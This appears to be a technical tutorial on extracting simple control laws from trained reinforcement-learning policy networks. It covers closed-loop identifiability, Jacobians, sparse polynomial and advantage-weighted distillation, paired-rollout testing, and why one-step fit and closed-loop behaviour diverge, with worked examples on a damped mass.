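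Disturbances keep exciting the system for as long as the recording lasts. If small, independent random pushes keep changing the velocity, position and velocity eventually become uncorrelated, with the velocity's variance twice that of the position, and the regression can then estimate both gains clearly. The researcher should record the network's own output as the regression target, without any push added to the actuator. If the recording contains only the sum of the two and a push lasts for several steps, the regression attributes part of the push to the movement it caused.

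If the network has no memory, the researcher can more easily query it directly, changing one input at a time as before. A recurrent network's action also depends on its memory, so the researcher has to produce the variation during the run.

### Lessons from closed-loop identification

Control engineers encountered the same difficulty when they tried to measure industrial processes that were already under automatic control. Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, derived the exact conditions under which such measurements determine a process with one input and one output, when the feedback is linear and noise-free and no outside signal enters. In a broader treatment, Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, give an example that is as small as the one with the mass.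 A process and its controller follow

y(t) + a·y(t−1) = b·u(t−1) + e(t)

u(t) = g·y(t)

where e is noise. The estimates a + γg and b + γ fit the recordings equally well for every number γ. The input is always g times the output, so only the combination a − bg affects the data. Knowing g does not help.

Gustavsson and colleagues prove that an engineer can restore identifiability by changing the experiment in either of two ways. One is to add an extra signal to each input, varied enough that no fixed linear combination of its successive values is always zero. The other is to switch between different controllers during the recording. Two suitably different controllers are enough if the process has as many inputs as outputs.

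In law extraction the roles are reversed, because the controller is unknown and the system it controls supplies the feedback. An extra signal now means a push on the mass, and switching controllers corresponds to switching systems. Suppose the same network, still acting as −2p − 3v, controls an object with half the mass. The object settles along v = −0.76p, where the network's action is 0.29p. The two recordings give one equation each:

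−k + d = 1

−k + 0.76d = 0.29

With unrounded numbers, the solution is k = 2 and d = 3. Neither recording could have determined the gains alone.

Varied starts are not always enough. In the step-by-step version of the mass, the laws of motion imply that

p(t) − 2p(t−1) + p(t−2) − u(t−2) = 0

in every run without disturbances, whoever is in control. If a law reads these four numbers, the researcher can add any multiple c of the left-hand side to its formula without changing a single action. The altered law matches the original from every starting state, even in its own rollouts. A push of size w on the velocity breaks the equation, and two steps later the altered law adds c·w to its action. Only recordings with disturbances, or direct queries of the network, can therefore determine the gains on such a window.

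The researcher can detect both problems from the correlation matrix of the variables. An eigenvalue close to zero means that some combination of the variables hardly varied, so the recordings contain little information about its gain. The check is harder in the setting Gustavsson and colleagues studied, because the answer can depend on the true order of the process. The recordings alone therefore cannot in general confirm afterwards that the estimated process is the right one.

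Feedback does not in itself make estimates less accurate. In the simple systems Gustavsson and colleagues studied, experiments without feedback were not necessarily better than experiments with it when both had the same output variance. The researcher can therefore leave the network in control and perturb the system as much as the task allows.

### Regression gains and the network's Jacobian

One can also obtain gains directly from the network, without regression. If the network computes u = f(z), its Jacobian J at an operating point z* contains the derivative of each action with respect to each input. Near that point,

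u ≈ f(z*) + J·(z − z*)

For a feedforward network with weight matrices W₁ to W_L, the chain rule gives

J = D_L W_L ⋯ D₂W₂D₁W₁

Each D is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of that layer's activation functions at the operating point. For the network that outputs −2p − 3v, the Jacobian is (−2, −3) at every state, including those on the line where regression fails.

A nonlinear network's Jacobian varies with the input. Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, linearised small feedforward networks at different inputs. When activation functions saturated, the input had less influence on the hidden units, and a different subset of units became dominant. The networks were illustrations and were not used for control, but the effect would carry over to a policy.

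Regression gains are averages over the recorded states. If the variables follow a normal distribution, the least-squares gains equal the average of the Jacobian over that distribution. In the earlier example with the limited action, the derivative of the action is −2 while the position is between −0.5 and 0.5, and zero elsewhere. The position is in that range about 38% of the time, which gives a regression gain of −0.77, although the derivative does not equal −0.77 at any position.

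The Jacobian at the target is the right choice for determining whether small deviations die out, but regression gains summarize large movements better. If the two differ greatly, the network may be strongly nonlinear over the recorded states, or the recordings may not determine the gains. The second possibility is a reason to check the eigenvalues before concluding anything about the network.

The Jacobian also has limitations. It measures how the action changes with the network's inputs, so if these are pixels and the law reads positions, the researcher also needs to know how the pixels change with position. For a recurrent network, the derivative with respect to the current reading leaves out the effect of earlier readings through the memory. If a network switches abruptly between two extreme actions, its Jacobian is zero almost everywhere and very large in the thin region where it switches,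 so neither value is useful as a gain.

### Sparse polynomial laws: SINDy-RL

When one set of gains is too crude, the law can include products and powers of the variables. It remains linear in its coefficients, so the regression hardly changes. Zolman and colleagues adapted a method called sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy), which researchers usually apply to find equations of motion. SINDy-RL applies it to the system's dynamics, to the reward where necessary, and finally to the trained policy. For the policy, the steps are as follows:

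1. Simulate the network in control from varied starts, using the learned model of the dynamics in place of the expensive original simulator.
2. Add a little random noise to the visited states, and compute the network's mean action at each resulting state.
3. Evaluate a dictionary of candidate terms at those states. Here the dictionary contains the powers and products of the variables up to third degree.
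4. Fit the coefficients by ridge regression, delete those below a threshold and refit the rest, until no more drop out.
5. Repeat the fit on resampled data with some terms left out at random, and average the coefficients of the resulting 20 laws.

The noise in the second step adds states off the network's usual path, which are needed for the reason shown in the example with the mass. On a swing-up task, Zolman and colleagues compared six ways of choosing the states, including a regular grid and earlier recordings. Simulated rollouts gave much better laws, and adding noise to them did not make the laws worse. A grid wastes many of its points on states the system can never reach.

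In the swing-up task, a cart has to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. The network had 4,674 parameters, and the law had at most 55 coefficients. From 15 slightly different starts, the median return under the law was within about 1% of the network's, and the trajectories under the two controllers looked similar. For a simulated swimmer with three segments, the median returns also differed only slightly.

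The law is hard to read even though it has few coefficients. The fitted policies were not sparse, despite the deletion step. The cart's law is a cubic in five variables with most of its possible terms, and many of these are products with no obvious meaning. Some coefficients are also not unique on states that the cart can reach. The variables include the sine and cosine of the pole's angle, whose squares always add up to 1, so the cart's position x equals x·sin² + x·cos². Different coefficients on these three terms can therefore give the same action. Zolman and colleagues point out this kind of redundancy in their model of the dynamics.

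A fitted law can perform better than the network because it doesn't copy the network accurately. Zolman and colleagues continued to train a swing-up network until it became unstable near the upright position. The polynomial fitted to it balanced the pole steadily, and its median return was about 20% higher than the network's, although both scored far below the earlier network and its polynomial. The smooth polynomial had averaged out the network's erratic responses. This is useful if the law will replace the network, but someone who used the law to study the network would have missed the instability.

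The cylinder wake was the clearest failure. In this task, the policy rotates a cylinder in a flow to reduce its drag, and its only inputs are the lift coefficient and that coefficient's rate of change. The network reduced drag by 8.7%, but the law reduced it by only about 3.7%.

The network had learned to apply nearly full rotation in one direction or the other, with a thin curved band of weaker actions in between. A cubic polynomial cannot change that abruptly, so the law's band of weak actions was too wide. The choice of data also hurt the law, because most of the states used for fitting came from inside the loop that the network traced out in the learned model. When the law ran in the original simulator, the state drifted into regions with little data, where the law's action was weak, and had difficulty returning to the loop.

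The 20 fitted laws gave a warning of this. If C is the covariance matrix of their coefficients and θ(x) is the row of dictionary terms at state x, the variance of their predictions at that state is

θ(x)·C·θ(x)ᵀ

In the wake, this variance was low around the loop and high in the regions where the law got stuck. The variance helps show where more data are needed, and the researcher can then collect the network's actions at states the law itself visits. But more data would not make a cubic switch abruptly, so for a nearly on-off policy, fitting the boundary between the two actions and using full rotation on either side seems more promising, though Zolman and colleagues did not test this.

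Training a polynomial policy directly avoids imitation error. Botteghi and Fasel (2024), in *Parametric PDE Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Differentiable L0-Sparse Polynomial Policies*, trained one by reinforcement learning, with a penalty on the number of terms and a tanh function that keeps actions between −1 and 1. They report that the polynomial policy outperformed neural policies on a difficult partial differential equation. But it is a separate policy, so its coefficients cannot be used to explain a network that was trained separately.

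### Weighting errors by what they cost

Least squares counts an error of a given size equally in every state, even if it ruins the outcome in one and makes no difference in another. When the law is too simple to match the network everywhere, it may be better to allow errors where they are harmless. Dispoto and colleagues use the advantage function for this. Let Q(s,a) be the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted, if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the network. Let V(s) be the expected total if the network chooses that first action as well. The advantage is

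A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

If the network always takes the action with the highest Q, no action has a positive advantage, and the size of a negative advantage is how much return is lost by taking that action once and then following the network again.

The student computes a score for each action as a weighted sum of the standardised variables, and turns the scores into probabilities π(a|s) with a softmax function. Writing π_N for the network's probabilities, Dispoto and colleagues choose the weights to maximise

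E[Σₐ π(a|s)·A(s,a)] − η·E[Σₐ (π(a|s) − π_N(a|s))²]

Both averages are taken over states recorded while the network was in control. The first term penalises deviations that worsen Q, the second penalises all deviations, and η sets their relative weight. The method needs the network's estimates of Q for every action, but it can use a fixed set of recordings without querying the network again.

The objective comes from a lower bound on performance, adapted from earlier work on safe policy improvement. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ, the student's expected return minus the network's is at least

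E[Σₐ π(a|s)·A(s,a)] − γ/(2(1 − γ)³) · ‖π − π_N‖²

where the norm measures the largest difference between the two policies in any state. The bound needs the second term because the advantage assumes that the network takes over again after one deviation. A student in control continues with its own actions.

The bound is a very weak guarantee for the discount factors common in practice. At γ = 0.99, the factor in front of the norm is 495,000. If the student shifts 2% of the probability from one action to another in a single state, the bound allows a loss of at least 198, although the largest possible return is 100. Dispoto and colleagues set η to 0.01 in their pendulum experiments. The bound therefore explains the form of the objective but does not guarantee the fitted law's performance.

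The pendulum task was to balance a pole on a cart by choosing among 100 numbered actions. Dispoto and colleagues passed the numbers through a sine function, so several produced the same force. They fitted students to 3, 5 or 10 recorded trajectories and repeated each experiment with six random seeds. Imitation alone came close to the network's performance and improved with more trajectories. Adding the advantage term raised the average return and reduced its variation, because the advantage shows which differently numbered actions are interchangeable. The test favours the method, since the researchers introduced these duplicates deliberately, and an ordinary regression on the force itself would not have been affected by them.

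In Mountain Car, imitation alone was enough, since the linear student performed about as well as the network with or without the advantage term. Small errors matter little in this task, so the advantage term had little to improve. The student's weights were also easy to interpret. Its large position weights for the leftward actions fit the way the car backs up to gain momentum.

The trading agent's linear student earned a profit that Dispoto and colleagues call satisfactory compared with the original's. For both buying and selling short, the student's weights on the two volumes in the imbalance rule described earlier were nearly equal in size and opposite in sign. The rule is profitable only without transaction costs, and the simulated market had none. The agent also gained little or nothing from looking beyond the next price change, so the experiment is a weak test of errors that build up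 over time.

With continuous actions, the same idea leads back to least squares. Suppose the network's action u is the best one according to Q. A small error û − u then costs about ½·c(s)·(û − u)², where c(s) measures how sharply Q falls on either side of u. Minimising the total cost gives

g = (ZᵀCZ)⁻¹ZᵀCa

where C is now a diagonal matrix of the values c(s). Dispoto and colleagues leave continuous actions to future work. The weighted gains would emphasise the states where precision pays, so they can differ from the ordinary gains even when both regressions use the same recordings. If the aim is to describe the network's behaviour, the unweighted fit is the more natural starting point, and the weighted one is better suited to a law that has to take the network's place.

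## Running the law in place of the network

Once the law is fitted, the researcher puts it in control and compares its rollouts with the network's.

### Setting up the comparison

A sound test goes through these steps:

1. Decide which starting states, disturbances and rollout lengths the test will cover.
2. Choose the measures, and a tolerance for each, before the law has run.
3. Run the network and the law from the same starting states with the same disturbances.
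4. Run the network again from those states with new random seeds. The difference between its two sets of runs is the noise floor.
5. For each measure, compute the difference within each pair of runs, then the mean difference and a 95% confidence interval.
6. Accept the law on that measure only if the whole interval lies within the tolerance.

Applying the same disturbances to the network and the law makes small differences between them visible. Suppose random pushes with a standard deviation of 0.1 change the velocity of the mass at every step. The network acts as u = −0.2p − 0.5v, and the law has a damping gain of 0.45 instead of 0.5. With the same pushes, the root-mean-square difference between the positions under the two controllers is about 0.04. With different pushes it is 0.44, hardly more than the 0.42 between two runs of the network itself. The change in gain therefore affects the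 positions only about a tenth as much as a different set of pushes does.

The environment needs its own random number generator so that the law can face the same disturbances as the network. If the network samples its actions from the environment's generator, replacing the network with a law that draws no random numbers changes the disturbances.

Kong and Fresca paired runs in this way in most of their fluid-flow tests. From each starting state they simulated the flow once with the controller and once without it, and reported the percentage by which the controller reduced the objective J:

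G = 100 × (J_without − J_with) / J_without

To test an extracted law, the researcher puts the network's run in the place of the uncontrolled one.

With n pairs, a mean difference D and a standard deviation s of the differences, the 95% confidence interval is roughly D ± 1.96·s/√n, so halving its width takes four times as many pairs. Finding no significant difference between the law and the network isn't enough, because a handful of rollouts will often give that result with an interval wide enough to include both zero and large differences.

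An uncertainty interval computed over starting states applies only to one network and the law fitted to it. Retraining the network with another seed could produce a different policy and a different law. Kong and Fresca therefore state for each result whether the uncertainty comes from starting states, training seeds or both.

The starting states also affect the result. In the cart-pole task, every episode begins with all state variables within 0.05 of zero, so the pole is almost upright. Dahlin and colleagues compared their trees with the network from a grid of starts that extended to the angles and positions at which an episode ends. They suggest this may be why some trees' fidelity scores had no clear relation to their performance, since real episodes rarely reach many of those states. It is better to report results from ordinary and extreme starts separately.

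### What to measure

No single number covers everything that can differ between two sets of rollouts.

| Measure | How to compute it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Total reward in each rollout | Different movements that earn the same reward |
| Survival | Steps until failure or the time limit | Everything about the motion short of failure |
| Trajectory distance | Root-mean-square gap between paired states at each time step | Similarity of shape, when only the timing differs |
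| Visited states | Difference between the histograms of states | The order of the states |
| Action spectrum | Power of the action signal at each frequency | Whether the actions push in the right direction |
| Recovery | Largest deviation and settling time after a push | Pushes of other sizes and directions |

Trajectory distance can be large even when the two motions look nearly identical to an observer. If the mass swings with a period of 20 steps under the network and 21 under the law, the two are in opposite phase after 210 steps, and the gap between them reaches twice the amplitude of the swing. The distance should therefore be plotted against time, next to the noise floor at the same time steps.

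A histogram of positions is the same for a slow swing and a fast one of equal size, so it should include velocities too.

The action spectrum matters most when the law will control real hardware. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, trained a network to make a cat-sized four-legged robot walk as fast as possible. The network reached 0.81 metres per second in simulation but only 0.04 on the real robot. They attribute the failure to rapidly alternating commands, which made the movement jerky and can damage the motors. These commands would have shown up in the action spectrum but not in the simulated speed. However, the spectrum does not depend on sign, so a law that outputs the exact negative of the network's actions has an identical spectrum even though it drives the mass away from the target.

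Some failures appear only when the system is disturbed. As long as nothing disturbs the mass, the position-only law u = +0.01p from the example with correlated variables follows the network's settled path exactly. If 0.01 is added to the velocity once, the mass departs from its previous course by at most 0.012 under the network, but under the law the departure reaches 5.9 after 50 steps.

A test can apply random pushes throughout an episode or a single push at a fixed moment. In simulation, Raffin and colleagues applied a force of 5 newtons in a random direction with a probability of 5% per step, or about 50 pushes per episode. A single push is easier to interpret because one can follow the return to the target step by step.

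### Linear models of the rollouts

Another way to compare rollouts is to fit a simple model to each set and compare the models. Redman (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control*, fitted models of the form

z(t+1) = A·z(t) + B·u(t)

to the trajectories of trained agents. Here z contains the state together with several earlier states, which helps a linear model approximate nonlinear motion. These models predict the next state from the current state and action, whereas a control law predicts the action.

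For each model, Redman computed the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of A, which determines how fast the slowest pattern of motion fades, or whether it grows. He also computed the rank of the matrix [B, AB, A²B, …], which is the number of independent directions in which the actions can move z. He tracked both throughout training for 25 separately trained agents per algorithm, on three standard tasks.

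On the cart-pole task, agents trained with an algorithm called A2C earned nearly the same reward throughout the later part of the first 1,000 training epochs. Over the same period, the fitted model's largest eigenvalue moved closer to 1, which Redman interprets as greater stability, and its rank rose. When he trained such agents for longer, their reward began to increase and was much higher by epoch 1,600. On a task called Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-link arm, agents trained with two different algorithms earned similar rewards after about 6,000 epochs, but their fitted models had very different ranks. Fitted models can therefore differ even when agents earn similar rewards. How to interpret the models depends on the task, though. On Acrobot, better agents had smaller eigenvalues, which Redman attributes to the brief, unsteady motion that a swing-up requires.

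Redman compared agents with each other. A and B are awkward for comparing a network with its extracted law because they describe the system, which is the same for both controllers. For the mass, both eigenvalues of A are 1 whichever controller is used. Also, if a linear law computes u = Kz exactly, the recordings determine only A + BK, which is the identification problem from the previous section.

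It is simpler to leave out the action and fit z(t+1) = M·z(t) to each set of rollouts. For the earlier pair with k = 0.20 and damping gains of 0.21 for the network and 0.19 for the law, the eigenvalues of M have an absolute value of 0.995 under the network and 1.005 under the law. The fit can detect this difference before the mass has moved far.

### Partial substitution

The law can also take over only part of the work, which reduces the risk on real equipment and helps to locate a failure.

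In the most cautious version, the network stays in control while the law computes actions that are not applied. This is the one-step test on fresh rollouts. Letting the law control the system while the network computes the action it would have taken is more informative, because it compares the two in the states that the law visits. A recurrent network has to receive every reading from the start of the run, since its memory would otherwise be out of date. If the network takes past actions as inputs, those should be the law's, because they moved the system.

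A blend applies a weighted average of the two actions:

u = (1 − α)·u_network + α·u_law

As α rises from 0 to 1, control passes gradually from the network to the law. If the network's damping gain is 0.21 and the law's is 0.19, the blended gain is 0.21 − 0.02α. The swings die out only if this gain exceeds k = 0.20, so the loop is stable for α below 0.5 and unstable above it. A law can therefore do well when blended with the network and fail alone, because the network was correcting its errors. Averaging can also produce an action that neither controller would choose. If the network steers left around an obstacle and the law steers right, the blend can drive straight into it. When the actions are discrete, the researcher can instead pick at random which controller acts at each step.

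In a handover, one controller runs the system up to a chosen step, then the other takes over. If the law succeeds after a late handover but not from the start, the difficulty is in the opening phase. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* mentions an "initial 2-second problem" with its pole-balancing tree and remedies it by emphasising data from the beginning of episodes. A law with memory, such as a running integral, should be updated alongside the network before the handover so that it starts with the right values.

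Handing over control from the network late in a run makes the test easy, because once the mass has settled onto its path, the law u = +0.01p can continue the run perfectly. The score should also count only the steps after the handover, since the network's good start would otherwise raise it.

### Fidelity and performance

Researchers use "fidelity" to mean different things. *ReShap* defines it as the percentage of states in which the two policies output the same action, which is a one-step measure. Dispoto and colleagues use an objective with separate terms for similarity and performance, and they want the linear policy most similar to the network rather than the best one for the task.

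Many studies report only performance. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) tested a distilled policy in a simulation based on data from a Belgian offshore wind farm. The policy reduced imbalance costs, which arise when a farm delivers more or less power than planned, by 82%, compared with 93% for the network. It also did better than a distilled decision tree and a simple price threshold. These figures matter to an operator choosing a controller, but they don't show when the distilled policy acted differently from the network.

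The power-grid study by Dmitruka and Freivalds shows how far fidelity and performance can diverge. Their agent chooses among 219 switching actions to prevent overloads in a small simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. They extracted two policies from it: a decision tree with 100 leaves, and a random forest that combines the votes of 100 trees. They tested both on 100 held-out episodes of up to 6,048 five-minute steps, or three weeks.

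| Controller | Total steps | Episodes completed | Mean reward | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 158,437 | 3 | 1,821 | not reported |
| Network | 388,372 | 37 | 4,530 | — |
| Decision tree | 472,802 | 59 | 5,584 | 78.3% |
| Random forest | 472,804 | 59 | 5,581 | 63.3% |

Both students kept the grid running about 22% longer than their teacher. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance in which episodes were chosen. The tree's mean reward was 1,054 higher than the teacher's, with a 95% interval of about 400 to 1,700, calculated from the reported standard deviations by treating the two sets of episodes as independent. However, the study trained only one teacher, so the interval doesn't show whether students would also keep the grid running longer than other teachers.

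The tree outperformed the network, so it did not copy the network faithfully. In at least 22 of the 100 episodes, the tree completed the three weeks and the network did not. The two students performed almost identically although their agreement with the network differed by 15 percentage points, so agreement did not predict performance here. Shuffling one input at a time showed that the network depended mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the students depended mainly on how the grid was connected.

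Dmitruka and Freivalds offer three explanations. First, the network had not finished training and sometimes sampled poor actions, whereas the students always take the same action in the same state. Second, the training data contained only states in which a line was above 85% of its limit, so the students concentrated on decisions that mattered. Third, trees are well suited to the on-off variables describing the connections. Running the network with its most probable action every time would test the first explanation, but they report no such run. Testing a much simpler rule would also help, since a single leaf covers 89.6% of the tree's samples and always selects the same switching action.

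The tree's higher score did not make it safer in every episode. In one that both students completed, it briefly pushed a line above 120% of the line's limit. Dmitruka and Freivalds therefore regard the tree as a candidate controller that would need additional safeguards. The SINDy-RL polynomial that outperformed its erratic swing-up network is a similar case.

### Fifty successes and the claim of stability

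The decision tree from the inverted-pendulum study equals its network in return and survival, with 50 successes in 50 episodes. The difference is visible only in the forces and the motion, where the tree switched rapidly and the network acted smoothly. The paper warns that this switching could wear out real machinery. It suggests smoothing the tree's output with a filter, but a filter delays the action, so the filtered tree would be a new controller that needs its own test.

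The paper also claims that the bounded rocking "mathematically proves" bounded-input bounded-output (BIBO) stability, which means that every bounded input, such as a disturbance of limited size, leads to a bounded output. The runs don't prove this, for several reasons.

- The definition covers every bounded input, and 50 runs can include only a few. The researchers added noise to the network's actions when they collected training data, but they describe no disturbance test of the tree.
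- A swing that grows by 0.1% per step and starts at 0.05 radians is still only 0.14 radians wide after the 1,000 steps of a run, well inside the failure limit of about 0.21.
- An episode ends when the angle passes the limit. That the angle stayed bounded in the successful runs only repeats that they were successful.
- Even for the same kind of start, 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8%, at 95% confidence.

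The paper also gives two contradictory figures for the rocking, about ±0.5 radians and within ±0.209 radians. Rocking of 0.5 radians would have ended every episode in failure, so at least one figure must be wrong. The abstract claims only that the simulations "indicate" stability.

A proof has to cover all states in some region, for example by showing that the law returns the system to that region under any disturbance of a given size. For a linear law on a known linear system, the eigenvalues are enough to prove stability. With k = 0.2 and d = 0.5, both eigenvalues have an absolute value of 0.84, which is below 1 and so proves BIBO stability for the mass as long as the linear equations hold.

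### How easy is the task?

A law can do well in control simply because the task is easy. Two additional controllers help to rule this out.

The first is a linear law with the same interface, trained directly on reward without the network. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained such laws on the MuJoCo locomotion tasks, a standard set of simulated walking, hopping and swimming robots. Their method changes all the gains slightly in random directions, runs the altered laws and moves the gains towards those that earned more reward. It needed no more simulated experience than the best methods of the time and at least 15 times less computation than the fastest competing method. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) concludes that these benchmarks seem to reward exploiting approximations in the simulator more than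 sensible walking.

If the directly trained law gets as high a return as the network, a high return from the extracted law is weak evidence that it copied anything from the network. The extracted law should then at least be closer to the network than the directly trained law is on other measures, such as trajectory distance or recovery. If the directly trained law succeeds and the extracted law fails, a linear law can do the task and the imitation is at fault. The directly trained law needs to be trained with many seeds, because Mania and colleagues found that results varied greatly between training runs.

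The second control replays a fixed sequence of the network's actions and ignores the state. If the replay does as well as the network, the task doesn't require feedback, and closed-loop success is weak evidence about the law's gains. The replay must start from a different state or be subject to different disturbances than the recording, because in a deterministic simulator a replay from the original start reproduces the original run exactly. The mass does need feedback. If its starting velocity differs by 0.01, the replay is off by 0.5 after 50 steps, and the error continues to grow.

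Raffin and colleagues tested a more flexible form of open-loop control on five MuJoCo tasks. Each joint follows a target angle given by

q(t) = a·sin(θ(t) + φ) + b

where the phase θ advances at one speed in one half of the cycle and at another speed in the other half. With about a dozen adjustable numbers, these oscillators performed about as well as networks trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm, though not as well as the best networks, trained with SAC. Success on these tasks is thus poor evidence that a law has captured how a network uses its sensors. The control was not entirely without feedback, since a proportional-derivative controller at each joint turned the target angles into torques.

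False readings from one sensor worsened the networks' performance but did not affect the oscillators, although random pushes did. Ordinary SAC networks were very sensitive to that sensor, but SAC networks trained with noise on it learned to ignore it, so it was not essential to the task. A law extracted from an ordinary network should therefore include the sensor if the aim is to reproduce the network, but could leave it out if the aim is to perform the task well.

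In *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023), agents controlled the first 15 steps of an episode normally. A model that predicts each action from the previous ones then generated the rest open-loop, without observing the state. One such model, based on a file-compression algorithm, did well on running and walking, which repeat the same movements. When a simulated fish had to swim to a target, uniformly random actions earned more reward after the handover than actions from the model that generally performed best.

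Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) had already found that a policy for an Atari game may not need feedback. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, they converted recurrent networks into finite-state machines, which move between a limited number of memory states and output one action in each. The machines for Bowling and Freeway did not use the screen and still matched the networks' scores. The one for Freeway always moved up. In Breakout, the network scored 773 and the machines at most 423. After clearing the first board, the player must press a button to continue, and the machine never did. That moment is too rare to have much effect on a score that averages how often the machine and the network agree.

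In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2021), Danesh, Koul and colleagues simplified finite-state machines by removing branches one at a time wherever the next state depended on the observation. They kept each change if the score did not fall beyond a set threshold. In all seven deterministic Atari games they studied, this left a fixed sequence of actions with no loss of score. The method did not work for a lunar lander with random starts, where 184 of 195 decision points remained in one machine and 230 of 249 in another. It also did not produce machines that were easy to analyse for Atari games with randomness.

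Most of the original machines responded to the screen. In Pong, one machine chose between action sequences based on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. With that choice removed, the fixed sequence performed as well as the network but no longer reproduced its behavior.

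## Why one-step fit and rollout behaviour come apart

In closed loop, each error the control law makes changes the next state, and the loop either damps or amplifies that change. A small error can therefore ruin a rollout, while a large one may hardly affect it.

### How an error travels round the loop

Suppose the system is linear and the network multiplies the state x by a row of gains N:

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t)

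u(t) = N·x(t)

The law uses gains L instead. Let both start from the same state, and write Δ(t) for the law's state minus the network's state at time t. Subtracting the network's equation from the law's gives

Δ(t+1) = (A + BL)·Δ(t) + B·r(t)

Here r(t) = (L − N)·x(t) is the law's residual at the state the network visited. This is the error that the one-step test squares and averages. It enters the next state through B, and from then on the matrix A + BL carries it forward. After t steps, the gap between the two rollouts is

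Δ(t) = Σ (A + BL)^(t−1−j)·B·r(j), summed over j from 0 to t − 1

Let ρ be the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of A + BL. If ρ is below 1, old residuals fade, and a constant residual at each step adds up to roughly 1/(1 − ρ) times its own size, which is 10 times at ρ = 0.9 and 100 times at ρ = 0.99. If ρ is above 1, every residual keeps growing. At ρ = 1.01, it is 2.7 times as large after 100 steps and about 21,000 times as large after 1,000.

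The one-step score contains r but not A + BL, because the recordings come from the loop with the network in control, A + BN. The loop with the law in control, A + BL, can be unstable even when A + BN is stable.

The same gap also satisfies

Δ(t+1) = (A + BN)·Δ(t) + B·e(t)

where e(t) is the law's action minus the network's at the state the law has reached. In this form the network's stable loop carries the errors, but the errors themselves can grow as the law moves away from the recorded states. Computing the network's action while the law is in control measures e(t) directly.

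Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, use a condition that also covers nonlinear systems. It compares two runs with states x and x′ and actions u and u′, and requires constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that

‖x(t+1) − x′(t+1)‖ ≤ C·ρ^t·‖x(1) − x′(1)‖ + Σ C·ρ^(t−j)·‖u(j) − u′(j)‖

with the sum running over j from 1 to t. The effect of any difference in state or action then shrinks exponentially. If the system with the student in control meets this condition, the student's extra cost over a run is at most

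C·(2 + ℓ)/(1 − ρ)

times its total one-step error on the teacher's states. The constant ℓ limits how fast the student's action can change with the state, and a similar limit applies to the cost. The factor does not depend on the length of the run. However, the condition concerns the loop with the student in control, and a stable teacher does not guarantee it.

### A small error that removes the damping

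Let the mass move in continuous time with k = 1 and d = 0.2, so that the network acts as u = −p − 0.2v. Independent random pushes add σ² to the variance of the velocity per unit of time. The energy of the mass is

E = ½v² + ½kp²

The restoring force only moves energy between kinetic and potential. Damping removes energy at the rate d·v², and the pushes add σ²/2 per unit of time on average. When these rates balance, the average of v² is σ²/(2d). Kinetic and potential energy are equal on average, so the average of p² is σ²/(2dk). Position and velocity are uncorrelated.

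The best law that reads position alone is therefore u = −kp. Its score is

R² = k²·Var(p) / (k²·Var(p) + d²·Var(v)) = k/(k + d²) = 1/1.04

or about 0.96. But under this law nothing removes energy, so the mean energy rises by σ²/2 per unit of time without limit. The network's mean energy is σ²/(2d). If the law starts from states typical of the network, its mean energy after time t is 1 + d·t times the network's. After 50 time units it is 11 times the network's, and the swings are about 3.3 times as wide.

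The position-only law scores well because damping contributes little to the action at any one moment. The effect of damping accumulates because it always opposes the motion, whereas the restoring force removes in one part of the swing the energy it adds in another. The score is even more misleading when the network has less damping. At d = 0.1, the position-only law reaches an R² of 0.99, but its closed loop still has no damping.

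Comparing the law with a baseline that repeats the network's last action can reveal the problem, depending on the recording interval. With recordings every 0.1 time units, repetition has an R² of 0.99, and the law's score relative to it, S, is about −2.4. With recordings every 0.5 time units, repetition predicts much less accurately, and the same law scores S = 0.84, although its closed-loop behaviour is the same.

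### A large error that hardly moves the mass

Now suppose that a recurrent network adds a rapid oscillation, or dither, to its action:

u = −p − 0.2v + a·sin(20t)

If the value of a gives the dither the same variance as the rest of the action, the law u = −p − 0.2v has an R² of only about 0.5, although it contains everything in the action that responds to the state.

The mass is too sluggish to follow the dither. With the network in control, an extra action of amplitude 1 and frequency ω moves the position by an amplitude of

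1/√((k − ω²)² + d²ω²)

At ω = 20, this factor is 1/399. In root-mean-square terms, the dither moves the position by 0.26% of its usual spread and the velocity by about 5%. At ω = 1, the mass's natural frequency, the factor is 5, about 2,000 times as large. The error from the missing damping term is concentrated around that frequency.

One can account for this before running the law by adding its recorded residuals to the network's actions in simulation and measuring how far the system moves. When the law omits damping, the residuals make up 4% of the variance of the actions but displace the position by 71% of its usual spread. This test underestimates the effect of the omission because the network's damping is still active in the simulation.

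So if we reject laws for having a low R², we can discard one that moves the mass almost exactly as the network does. The dither still matters if the law must also match the network's action spectrum.

### When one controller can replace another

Control engineers have long studied a similar problem called controller reduction, where a simpler controller replaces a complicated linear one. Anderson and Liu (1989), in *Controller Reduction*, argue that the approximation should often be frequency-weighted, so that errors count more at some frequencies than at others. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *On Controller Reduction in Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control with Performance Bounds*, warn that closely approximating the controller does not guarantee similar performance in closed loop.

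A classical criterion from this literature states when a replacement is safe. Let P be the system's response from action to sensor reading, and let the action be −K times the reading. If K stabilises the system, then K′ does too, provided that

- K and K′ have the same number of unstable poles, and neither has a pole on the imaginary axis
- the size of (K′ − K)P/(1 + KP) stays below 1 at every frequency

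An unstable pole is a pattern in the controller's memory that grows by itself, so a law with fixed gains and no memory has no unstable poles. This form of the criterion does not cover a law with an integral term, because the integral term puts a pole on the imaginary axis.

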